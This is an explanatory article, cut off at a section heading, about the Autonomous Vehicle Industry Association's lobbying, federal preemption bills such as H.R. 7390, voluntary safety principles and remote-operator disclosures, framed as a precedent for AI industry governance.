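# The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association as a precedent for AI industry lobbying and governance

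## The trade group and who regulates driverless vehicles

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA) is the US trade group for companies that build, run or supply driverless vehicles. It is a main actor in the long fight over driverless-vehicle law, which commentators on AI policy use as a precedent. Some see the fight as a warning about industry lobbying, while others see it as a warning about Congress failing to act. Most of this commentary covers the fight as a whole, including carmakers, technology companies, trial lawyers and state officials, and little of it studies AVIA alone.

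### Members and money

Ford, Lyft, Uber, Volvo Cars and Waymo (the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) founded the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association in 2016 as the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets. *Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets rebrands as AVIA* (Butcher, 2022) reported that the group took its present name in January 2022, after tripling its membership in five years. The trade news site Truckinginfo listed fifteen member companies at the time, most of them developers of driving systems.

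Jeff Farrah has been chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association since October 2022. He listed 33 members in *Hit the Road, Mac*, his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee (Farrah, 2026).

| Kind of company | Members in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers of driving systems | Aurora, Avride, Bot Auto, Gatik, Kodiak, Motional, Nuro, Plus, Stack, Tier IV, Torc Robotics, Waabi, Waymo, Zoox |
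| Car and truck makers | Ford, General Motors, Honda, International, Rivian, Volkswagen Group of America, Volvo Autonomous Solutions, Volvo Cars |
| Ride-hailing, delivery and retail | Amazon, DoorDash, Lyft, Uber, UPS |
| Suppliers and service firms | AVRS, Cavnue, Discount Tire, NGV, TaskUs, Terawatt |

All five founding members still belong to the association. Five of the fifteen companies that were members in 2022 no longer do, including Argo AI and Cruise, the robotaxi unit of General Motors. Tesla is not a member, although it is the company much of the public most associates with self-driving cars.

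AVIA is small. Its tax filings, collected on ProPublica's page *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association*, show revenue of $315,000 in 2016 and $1.96 million in 2024. The data service Legis1 counted about $2.37 million in federal lobbying across 47 filings between 2016 and the third quarter of 2025. That averages roughly $250,000 a year, but the recent pace is faster, with $100,000 going to the law firm Venable in that last quarter alone. Waymo alone spends more than $1 million a year, according to Legis1, so AVIA's filings greatly understate the industry's total lobbying.

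The filings also omit much of AVIA's own work because they cover only federal lobbying. Siviq's *Venable LLP*, a compilation of tax data, reports that AVIA paid Venable $808,059 in 2022 for legal and lobbying services combined, about three-fifths of its spending that year. Ariel Wolf, AVIA's general counsel when it was renamed, was also one of its lobbyists at Venable. AVIA didn't register its first in-house lobbyist until September 2025.

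Some of the lobbyists the association has hired through outside firms used to work for its own regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). ProPublica's *Lobbying by Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association* lists David Strickland, a former head of NHTSA, along with the agency's former director of government affairs and one of its former senior attorneys, though they may not all still work for AVIA. The group also lobbies in state capitals. VPAP's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Assn*, a page of Virginia lobbying records, lists three people who registered for AVIA in early 2026. CalMatters' *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association* shows that Wolf testified in California in 2023 and 2024, including on AB 316, a bill to keep human operators in automated trucks.

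### Why AVIA separates autonomy from driver assistance

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 2 system can steer and brake, but a human must supervise it at all times. At Level 3 the system drives, but a human must take over in certain situations. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human backup in the conditions its makers designed it for, and a Level 5 vehicle needs none anywhere. AVIA reserves the term "autonomous vehicle" (AV) for Levels 4 and 5, and around the time it changed its name it called on companies, officials and journalists to do the same.

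The association's stated reason is public trust and understanding, but there is also a plainer commercial reason. When a newspaper calls a crash involving a Tesla Level 2 system a "self-driving" crash, it hurts the reputation of AVIA's members. In late 2024, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* that Tesla accounted for the overwhelming majority of crash reports under a federal reporting order, and that those reports concerned Level 2 systems. This is partly because Tesla's cars send back unusually good data. Smith also passed on a rumour that some other companies prefer not to look.

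The distinction is correct, whether or not it is self-interested, and the law depends on it. A rule that a person must watch the road makes sense for a Level 2 car but defeats the purpose of a Level 4 one. Tesla has since made it harder to sort companies this way. Smith could still write in 2024 that Tesla made no automated vehicles, but in July 2026 the Reuters report *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026) named Tesla alongside Waymo among the companies racing to expand autonomous ride-hailing.

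### Two other associations

AVIA often signs letters with two larger trade groups, and accounts of "the industry" often don't distinguish among the three. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims on its *Membership* page to represent "the full auto industry", from carmakers to battery and chip producers. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the consumer electronics industry. Driverless vehicles are one concern among many for both. According to Legis1, the Alliance has also been fighting over whether electric cars must carry AM radio. CTA disclosed $1.37 million of lobbying on all subjects in the second quarter of 2026, according to Radio Ink's *Automaker and Big Tech Lobbying Hit Heavy On AM Act In Q2* (2026). That is more than half of the $2.37 million that Legis1 counted for AVIA over almost a decade.

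In a March 2025 letter, the Alliance asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy to assert NHTSA's role as sole regulator of self-driving "hardware, software and operation", according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. AVIA and CTA also signed. The request was broad because states mostly regulate the operation of vehicles. In Senate testimony eleven months later, Farrah took a narrower position, placing vehicle "design, construction, and performance" under federal authority and praising the states for their own laws. AVIA's signature is some evidence that it supported the broader demand, but that demand came from the Alliance and differs from the position in Farrah's testimony.

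The three have also joined United for Autonomy, a coalition that started in November 2025 and includes disability groups, the American Trucking Associations and the US Chamber of Commerce. Each still signs in its own name, as they did on the coalition's February 2026 letter to the Senate, which the Consumer Technology Association published.

### What Washington regulates and what the states regulate

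The federal government and the states divide the regulation of ordinary cars fairly cleanly. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set how new vehicles must perform in areas such as braking, lighting and occupant protection. States license drivers, write traffic law, register and inspect vehicles and set insurance requirements, and their courts decide most questions of who pays after a crash. The main exception is commercial trucking, where a second federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, also regulates the driver through drug tests, limits on working hours and physical qualifications.

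Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state or local law. It is *express* when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are overridden. Congress did this in the Safety Act. Once a federal standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. For example, if NHTSA has set a stopping distance for new cars, a state cannot require manufacturers to meet a shorter one.

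Smith lists several limits to the clause. A state can demand more of the vehicles it buys for its own use. A jury can find a car defective even if it met every federal standard, although the Supreme Court has held that NHTSA may sometimes preempt such a finding, in two cases Smith calls "notoriously incongruent". The most important limit for AVs is that the clause applies only where a federal standard exists. As Smith described the law in late 2024, no federal standard set performance requirements for automated driving systems, and states were free to set standards on matters NHTSA had not addressed.

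Farrah's account of the law is therefore a little too simple. Farrah told the Senate that state laws are "inherently limited" to matters states can regulate, and that only the federal government can write uniform national rules on design, construction and performance. The second point is true, but only because of the word "uniform". Where NHTSA has not set a standard, the clause does not preempt a state rule on how the software performs merely because the rule concerns performance. Much of the industry's interest in a new federal statute or standard comes from that gap.

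Farrah counted 26 states with laws that permit the deployment of driverless vehicles, typically on condition that the vehicles obey traffic rules, carry insurance and follow agreed procedures with police and fire crews. Virginia has no such law. A legislative work group there voted in August 2026 to recommend a phased pilot for commercial operators under the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026).

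### When the driver is part of the vehicle

The old division of authority, in which states test drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles, assumes that the driver and the vehicle are separate. In an AV, the driver is part of the vehicle's equipment. A rule that vehicles must pull over for an ambulance, for example, is traffic law, which belongs to the states. But whether an AV obeys the rule depends on its sensors and software, which are matters of design and performance, so the states and the federal government can each claim authority over it.

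AVIA's own proposals mix federal and state regulation. It wants a federal rule under which manufacturers would explain how their systems comply with local traffic laws, which would put a state's road rules in a federal safety document. The District of Columbia's proposed *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* mixes the two from the local side, with guidance on when the human and when the driving system counts as the "driver" for liability, depending on the level of automation. Its sponsors hope to spare injured people long product-liability suits. A claim against a careless driver is usually simpler than a claim that a manufacturer's software was defective.

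Smith expects the confusion to grow even if Congress does nothing. A future NHTSA standard for automated driving could preempt some state AV rules, whether or not the agency intended it to. The federal definition of a defect could also expand to cover matters that states now regulate. A car that was safe when sold does not become defective because its owner lets the tyres go bald. But if the driving system starts a trip on bald tyres, which no reasonable human driver should do, that behaviour might itself count as a defect and fall under NHTSA's authority.

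### How federal oversight works

Manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, a system called self-certification. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but investigates afterwards if it has reason to. An AV that keeps the usual steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can therefore go on the road without any federal finding that its software drives well.

A vehicle without those controls has more trouble complying, because some standards assume a human driver. Its maker can argue that it complies anyway, as Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, did when it self-certified a vehicle with no steering wheel, though NHTSA seemed unconvinced. Or the maker can ask for an exemption, which the Safety Act caps at 2,500 new vehicles per manufacturer per year. NHTSA granted one to the delivery-robot company Nuro but left requests from Ford and General Motors undecided until both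 companies withdrew them. In July 2026, Zoox won the first exemption for paid robotaxis without human controls. Roy reported that it covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, bars sales to the public, and requires extra reports on crashes and on cars that stop where they shouldn't. NHTSA can adjust these conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave. The agency therefore supervises the software more closely when a company removes the steering wheel than when it keeps it.

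Any manufacturer must recall a vehicle that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if it met every standard, and both Waymo and Cruise have done so. NHTSA relies heavily on its 2021 Standing General Order to spot such risks. The order required about 100 companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance.

The order depends on companies reporting accurately. After one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise gave NHTSA a false report. It admitted this a year later and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. In the industry's favor, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers also concluded that federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement.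 AVIA has its own reasons to want the reporting to be believable, since Farrah cites data from the order to support the industry's safety record.

AVIA's preferred addition to this system is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company might claim that its truck is safe on a given stretch of highway at night. It would break that claim into smaller ones (the truck detects a stopped car in time, it pulls over safely if a sensor fails) and support each with test results and driving records. Oil and gas, aviation and defence already use the method, and Farrah noted that people have proposed it for AI systems too. Under AVIA's plan, NHTSA would require companies that deploy AVs commercially to write a safety case covering how the system works, how the company tested it and how it responds to a crash. Companies would provide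 the safety case "upon request" and continue to certify their own vehicles.

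## The campaign for federal law that overrides state rules

Since 2017, the industry has asked Congress to limit states' power over driverless vehicles in exchange for a new federal duty on companies, such as preparing a safety case. The terms have changed from bill to bill, and none of the bills has become law.

| Bill | What states would lose | What companies would owe | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
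| SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | Rules that unreasonably restrict AVs | Safety certifications sent to NHTSA | Passed the House |
| AV START Act (2017) | Rules on AV design and performance, once a maker files its report | Safety reports sent to NHTSA | Left Senate committee |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Bans on AVs that have a safety case, and separate reports on serious crashes | A safety case, shown to NHTSA on request | Left House subcommittee |
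| BUILD America 250 Act (2026), trucks and buses | Rules that the Transportation Department finds useless, incompatible or too burdensome | A safety case showing at least human-level safety | Left House committee |

### The first attempt, 2017 to 2018

In July 2017 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the House bill that became the SELF DRIVE Act. It would have overridden state and local rules that placed "unreasonable restrictions" on driverless vehicles, leaving courts to decide what was unreasonable. Manufacturers would have had to certify to NHTSA how they had dealt with safety, but would have benefited from a higher cap on exemptions from federal standards, which would have risen in steps from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000.

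The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 54–0. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill* (2017), the negotiated text had appeared online less than twelve hours before the committee met. The full House then passed the bill unanimously. The Eno Center's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* recounts that opponents were only starting to organise as the bill moved through the House, so the unanimous House vote is weak evidence of real agreement.

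The Senate's version, the AV START Act, began with the same preemption language. Senators then amended it so that it would override state rules only after a manufacturer had submitted a safety evaluation report to NHTSA. The bill cleared the Commerce Committee unanimously, and its sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

Senator Dianne Feinstein of California led the opposition to the bill. In March 2018 she and four other Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand, Ed Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Tom Udall, published a letter in which they objected to its preemption of state rules and its provisions on cybersecurity and consumer protection. They also objected to exempting companies from old safety standards with no deadline for writing new ones. Trial lawyers worried about binding arbitration, under which a passenger who had accepted an app's terms might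 be unable to sue in court after a crash. Cycling and pedestrian groups wanted more protection for people outside the vehicle. Other Democrats refused to let the bill cover trucks because of concerns about drivers' jobs.

The sponsors answered many of these points in a December 2018 draft. They added deadlines for new standards, clarified the preemption and liability language, and inserted the word "passenger" throughout to reassure truckers' unions. Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey still opposed the bill. Schakowsky, who had helped lead the House bill, objected to attaching the Senate text to a year-end spending bill. Congress turned to its dispute over a border wall, and the bill did not pass. New versions in 2020 and 2021 also failed.

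AVIA published its own policy frameworks in March 2023 and January 2025. It calls the later one, *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*, its "foundational policy document". In it, AVIA asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to write performance standards for autonomous trucks, so its request now included the vehicles that Democrats had kept out in 2018.

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

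Latta returned in January 2026 with a draft written with Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat. He introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives on 5 February as H.R. 7390. Under the bill, manufacturers would have to develop a safety case showing that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk before they could sell it. The safety case would cover, among other things, how the vehicle recognises the limits of the conditions it can handle, responds to pedestrians and school buses, obeys local traffic law and resists cyberattack. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to make this requirement a federal standard.

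Under H.R. 7390, as under AVIA's own plan, companies would hand over the safety case only on request. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic" because the bill did not require companies to submit safety cases routinely. On this point the states' position had worsened since 2018. The AV START Act would have overridden state rules only after a company had filed its report with the regulator, whereas H.R. 7390 would override them once the company had written its safety case.

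Enforcement could also be difficult. The law firm Sidley observed in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that federal vehicle standards must use objective terms, such as a measured stopping distance. The test in H.R. 7390 is instead whether a system responds "appropriately" or gives "sufficient" warning, so a regulator who found a safety case unconvincing might struggle to prove that it broke the law. The timing also favours companies, because the bill would override state bans as soon as a company had its safety case, even if NHTSA had not yet issued its standard. If the agency missed the 2027 deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress.

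The subcommittee approved the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. She gave no reason in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), but Smart Cities Dive attributed the votes against the bill to concerns about preemption and weak data reporting. Dingell predicted that Congress would still pass a bipartisan law.

### Three rules under H.R. 7390

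The operative clause would void any state or local law that "prohibits in whole or in part" a manufacturer from making, selling, importing or introducing an automated vehicle into interstate commerce, "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". Another clause would stop states from requiring manufacturers to report information about a "covered crash".

The bill would probably override a city's ban on robotaxis, because a ban would keep manufacturers from putting their vehicles into service there. But Sidley noted that the clause covers making, selling and introducing vehicles, which may leave room to regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence. The city could also argue that it was regulating the use of its streets, and the bill expressly preserves local control of congestion. A limit on empty robotaxis downtown at rush hour would be easier to defend on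 that ground than a total ban.

Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's chair, drafted an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) that would also preserve local authority over how vehicles operate, but only where that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. A city that bans cars because they have no human driver would have trouble meeting that test.

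The bill would partly override state rules that require companies to report every crash to the state's motor vehicle department, as California has required of companies testing there. A state could no longer require separate reports on crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist, if the driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The state could look up these crashes in a new federal database, but confidentiality rules would limit what it could publish. It could still require reports on minor crashes, though Bilirakis's text would have left fewer of these to the states by covering any crash with a police report. It could also require reports on incidents that aren't crashes, such as a car stalling in front of a fire engine.

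A speed limit would remain valid under the bill because it doesn't stop anyone from selling a vehicle, and the bill explicitly preserves state and local traffic law. A state limit of ten miles an hour for driverless cars alone might not, since manufacturers could call it a partial ban.

### A narrower deal for trucks

Legislation on automated trucks has moved separately, because a different House committee, Transportation and Infrastructure, oversees the operation of commercial vehicles. Vince Fong, a California Republican on that committee, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025 to let Level 4 and 5 trucks travel between states with nobody on board. In May 2026 the committee's leaders, the Republican Sam Graves and the Democrat Rick Larsen, put a longer set of rules for automated trucks and buses into the BUILD America 250 Act. That bill would authorise $580 billion over five years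 for roads, bridges, transit and rail, according to the National Association of Counties' *NACo Legislative Analysis* (2026).

The truck provisions would require more of companies than H.R. 7390 would. A manufacturer would have to argue that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the maker of a Level 4 or 5 truck would also normally take on the legal duties of a driver, which would make it easier to hold the company responsible after a crash. Remote drivers and dispatchers would have to be in the United States. School buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials would still need a human on board.

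States would lose much less. Federal law already lets the Transportation Department override a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the department finds that the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would confirm that this power extends to automated trucks. The department has seldom used this power. In the best-known case, in 2018, it overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the law, but courts no longer owe agencies that deference.

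AVIA expressed "strong support" for the bill anyway in a letter to Graves and Larsen on 19 May 2026. It praised the planned truck standards and a change to the rules on warning devices for stopped trucks, but did not mention preemption. AVIA's members evidently see value in a national standard even if states keep most of their powers. They may also expect more from the old law, which Sidley suggested an energetic regulator could use more aggressively against state limits on automated trucks.

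### Patchwork, China and scale

The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies face a "patchwork" of state rules. Some states require permits, some allow only testing and others require a driver behind the wheel. Farrah welcomed H.R. 7390 for offering "the regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment nationwide", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

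But the industry has grown a great deal without a federal law. According to the Eno Center, no company ran a commercial autonomous vehicle service in 2018. By early 2026, people could order a driverless ride in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix. AVIA wrote in its letter that its members had logged more than 360 million autonomous miles on US public roads. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that driverless trucks were also moving from testing to deployment while states were still writing their rules. The Eno Center concluded that the lack of a federal law is "not entirely prohibitive" of growth.

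That record refutes the strongest version of the patchwork argument, that companies cannot expand without Congress, though they might have expanded faster with a federal law. The record also reflects where companies were able to start, and some places, such as New York City, have resisted. The argument is stronger for trucks, because a robotaxi company can adapt its fleet to one city's rules, but a driverless truck cannot finish its route if the next state requires a driver.

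H.R. 7390 would leave much of the patchwork of state rules in place. States could still differ on traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion. The main power they would lose is the power to keep autonomous vehicles out, which suggests that bans are a bigger problem for the industry than differences between state rules.

Competition with China is another common argument. In 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put "Beating China" in the title of a hearing on self-driving vehicles, and AVIA warned in its letter that China has made AVs a national priority and is moving to dominate the industry. This is a reason for Congress to support American companies, but not necessarily by overriding the states. Dingell warned in her February remarks that China was pulling further ahead with every day of delay, but she voted against H.R. 7390 the same day. A 2025 federal rule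 restricts Chinese technology in connected cars, so Chinese robotaxis are not about to take over American streets, and the competition is mostly over investment and foreign markets.

The industry also says it needs scale to justify its investment. But one of the tightest limits on robotaxis without steering wheels is the federal exemption cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. Sidley noted that a separate draft by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the cap to 90,000. Congress could raise the cap without taking any power from the states.

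State and local officials reply that they deal with the consequences when the vehicles fail. The National Governors Association raised concerns about the loss of state authority, according to Legis1. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its complaints there after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked in January for more data on unexpected stops of this kind. The database proposed in H.R. 7390 would collect crashes and mileage, so it would miss many of the incidents that trouble cities most.

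Safety groups object to the exchange itself. In testimony on the January draft, Brooks (2026) criticised its "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" and the loss of accountability to state and local governments. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the bill "deeply flawed legislation". Their case is strongest where the federal duty is minimal, because a document that no regulator has to read would then be enough to remove a state's power to refuse a vehicle.

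The Teamsters, the union that represents many professional drivers, fear for jobs as well as safety, and have put much of their effort into state bills that would require a human operator. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) described an industry group that includes Waymo pushing for H.R. 7390 against union resistance. Insurers want access to crash data because they need to know whether a person or the software was driving before they can settle who pays. H.R. 7390 would leave insurance law to the states, but companies could still keep some crash data confidential.

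### Why the request travels with highway bills

Few bills pass Congress on their own, and a few determined members have repeatedly opposed the AV bills. Supporters have therefore tried to attach them to legislation that Congress cannot easily let lapse. They tried a spending bill in 2018 and, in 2026, surface transportation reauthorisation, which renews federal highway and transit funding every few years. A member who opposes the AV provisions then has to vote against road funding to block them.

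In February, Guthrie agreed that H.R. 7390 needed more work, but described the September deadline for the highway bill as "a time limit we're trying to meet". In the Senate, Ted Cruz called reauthorisation the perfect opportunity for AV legislation, while Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted Congress to address it separately.

Attaching an AV bill to a highway bill has drawbacks. The AV bill stalls if the highway bill does. Congress can also continue highway funding by extending the old law, which removes much of the pressure to accept anything new. Opponents can make their own demands of the same bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles H.R. 7390, called reauthorisation "an opportunity to save lives and put safety first" in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026).

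The industry can also seek federal rules through the agencies. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping brake-pedal requirements for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). By July, the administration was working on rules for how AVs behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Binding rules of this kind could override state rules without a new vote in Congress, but a later administration could try to rewrite them, which is one reason for companies to prefer a statute.

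The Transportation Department followed with a national AV strategy on 3 September 2026. The strategy can guide what the department does next but cannot override state law by itself.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The House has not passed the BUILD America 250 Act. Despite its headline, the Holland & Knight article *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a committee vote of 62–2 on 22 May. In July, Graves said the bill would not reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). By 18 November it had still gone no further than committee (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Congress has kept the existing programmes going until 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec.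 11*).

H.R. 7390 has made less progress. The tracking site Congress Docket lists the 12–11 subcommittee vote as the bill's last action. Peters and colleagues wrote in June that the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it, though its leaders still hoped to include the bill in the final highway package. The committee approved Guthrie's wider vehicle-safety bill, H.R. 7389, by 48–1, but that version had no major AV provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly preparing a bill to cover both cars and trucks. The AMERICA DRIVES Act has not become law either.

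Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current session, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. After the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, Larsen is likely to chair the transportation committee. Campaigners want him to drop the highway bill. Davis (2026) argued for this in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, mainly because of the bill's approach to transport funding. Larsen has said the committee will not start from scratch. That gives the truck provisions, which he helped introduce, a better chance of returning than H.R. 7390, which every Democrat on its subcommittee opposed.

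## Voluntary safety principles and opposition to mandatory human operators

With no federal performance standard for automated driving, companies have mostly decided for themselves what to promise about safety and how much to disclose. AVIA put some of those promises in writing in 2024. In 2023, it led the opposition to a California bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy automated truck.

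### The TRUST Principles

AVIA published its TRUST Principles in April 2024, six months after the Cruise crash in San Francisco. In that crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. California regulators accused Cruise of withholding video of the attempt to pull over and suspended its licence. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo car. Hawkins reported in *People are afraid of self-driving cars* that support for AVs had been falling in polls for years, and blamed the industry for assuming that trust could come later.

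The commitments that Hawkins and Farrah (2024), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, described vary in how easily an outsider could check them.

| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Support for a "safety-first" culture and governance at AV developers | Published policies, but not whether staff follow them |
| More community engagement and public education | Whether events and campaigns take place |
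| Working groups on the public's main concerns | Whether the groups exist and publish anything |
| A national council of police, first responders and industry | Who sits on it, whether it meets, and whether AVs still block emergency crews |

No regulator enforces any of the four principles. AVIA could criticise or expel a member that broke one, but a small association that depends on its members has little reason to do either. Cruise was a member when it misled regulators, and its penalties came from state and federal authorities.

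The principles resemble an older federal scheme. In 2016 NHTSA asked companies for a letter covering 15 areas of safety. In 2017 it cut the list to 12 and called the document a "voluntary safety self-assessment". A company would explain, for example, how it tested its system and what the vehicle would do if the system failed. Companies could put vehicles on the road without writing a self-assessment, and NHTSA did not approve those it received. Unlike a promise of public engagement, though, the scheme at least gave every company the same technical questions to answer.

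### What companies disclosed about remote operators

When a driverless car cannot proceed or its software has low confidence about how to, a remote worker looks at the scene and offers guidance, usually without steering or braking. In February 2026 Ed Markey, the Massachusetts senator who had opposed the 2018 AV bill, asked seven companies how this works. Five of them (Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) belonged to AVIA, and the other two were May Mobility and Tesla.

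All seven companies refused to say how often remote workers step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report Senator Edward J. Markey's office published that March. Markey's staff took the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are.

Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each agent helps one car at a time, at most about one car in 43 can be getting help at any moment, so people are clearly not driving the fleet remotely. But the ratio is little guide to how often the cars need help, which only the companies know. If a typical request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer nearly three requests per car per hour, so the cars could need help that often or almost never.

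The companies answered other questions more fully. Half of Waymo's remote workers were in the Philippines and needed only a local driving licence. Signals took an average of 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and these workers, compared with 150 for those in the United States. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, but Tesla gave no figures for its delays.

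Every company also said that its system would ignore dangerous advice. Federal crash investigators had already found one case in which this safeguard failed. A Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

The refusals are a problem for voluntary disclosure, even though Markey is a long-standing critic of the industry and some of the report's language is stronger than its evidence supports. Waymo publishes detailed comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers, which Farrah cited to the Senate in 2024. But companies that choose what to release are likely to release the flattering numbers first. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) called for federal oversight.

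### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

AVIA's promised council of first responders addressed a problem that cities had complained about since at least 2023. Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026) reported that NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to the industry on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. AVs had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison noted that human drivers who do this can face fines and even jail.

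Morrison's letter, excerpted in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, gave companies until the end of the month to meet officials and present solutions. The letter was a "call to action" and set no new rule. But Morrison said the agency would use its existing enforcement powers against developers that failed to fix serious problems. The excerpts include no count of incidents, and fleets had grown substantially since 2024, so the rate per mile may have fallen even as the total rose. Still, an administration that strongly supports the industry had concluded that two years of voluntary effort had not solved the problem.

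Cities want more than meetings, and in September the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) sent NHTSA its own recommendations, which it summarised in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

### The case for voluntary rules and the case against

Voluntary rules are quicker to write and revise. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body run under SAE, already had a best-practice document on dealing with first responders and announced a revision in the same month that AVIA published its principles (AVSC, 2024). NHTSA, by contrast, was only starting to draft its first major safety guidance since 2017 when Morrison wrote his letter. Companies also know their own systems better than any regulator does.

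The strongest argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to write a good binding test of driving in the objective terms that federal standards require. In July 2026 NHTSA said its work on AV performance standards that could meet this requirement was the first in the world. A bad standard could lock in one design, or reward companies for passing a test that has little to do with safety on the road.

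Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the public should not accept appeals for trust in place of regulation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argued that companies cultivate trust as part of a strategy to manage testing and deployment without interference. They proposed judging the companies by their conduct. Koopman also disputes the claim that standards are too immature to use, because engineers, many from the industry, have already written several. Koopman was the main author of one, UL 4600, which covers what belongs in a safety case for an autonomous product. A regulator could require companies to follow such standards instead of writing its own.

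Koopman also contributed to a framework that would regulate driverless cars like aircraft, which Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* describes. Aircraft makers, unlike carmakers, need government approval for a design before it carries passengers.

Much of this disagreement is about the effects of delaying deployment. If AVs already crash less than human drivers, a slow approval process leads to avoidable deaths. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars do crash less, but a weaker company could deploy under the same rules, and Waymo's record is not evidence that the other company's software is safe. The argument that standards are still immature is also much less persuasive for encounters with emergency vehicles than for driving in general, because regulators can penalise a company whose car blocks a fire engine without having a complete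 theory of safe driving.

### California's AB 316

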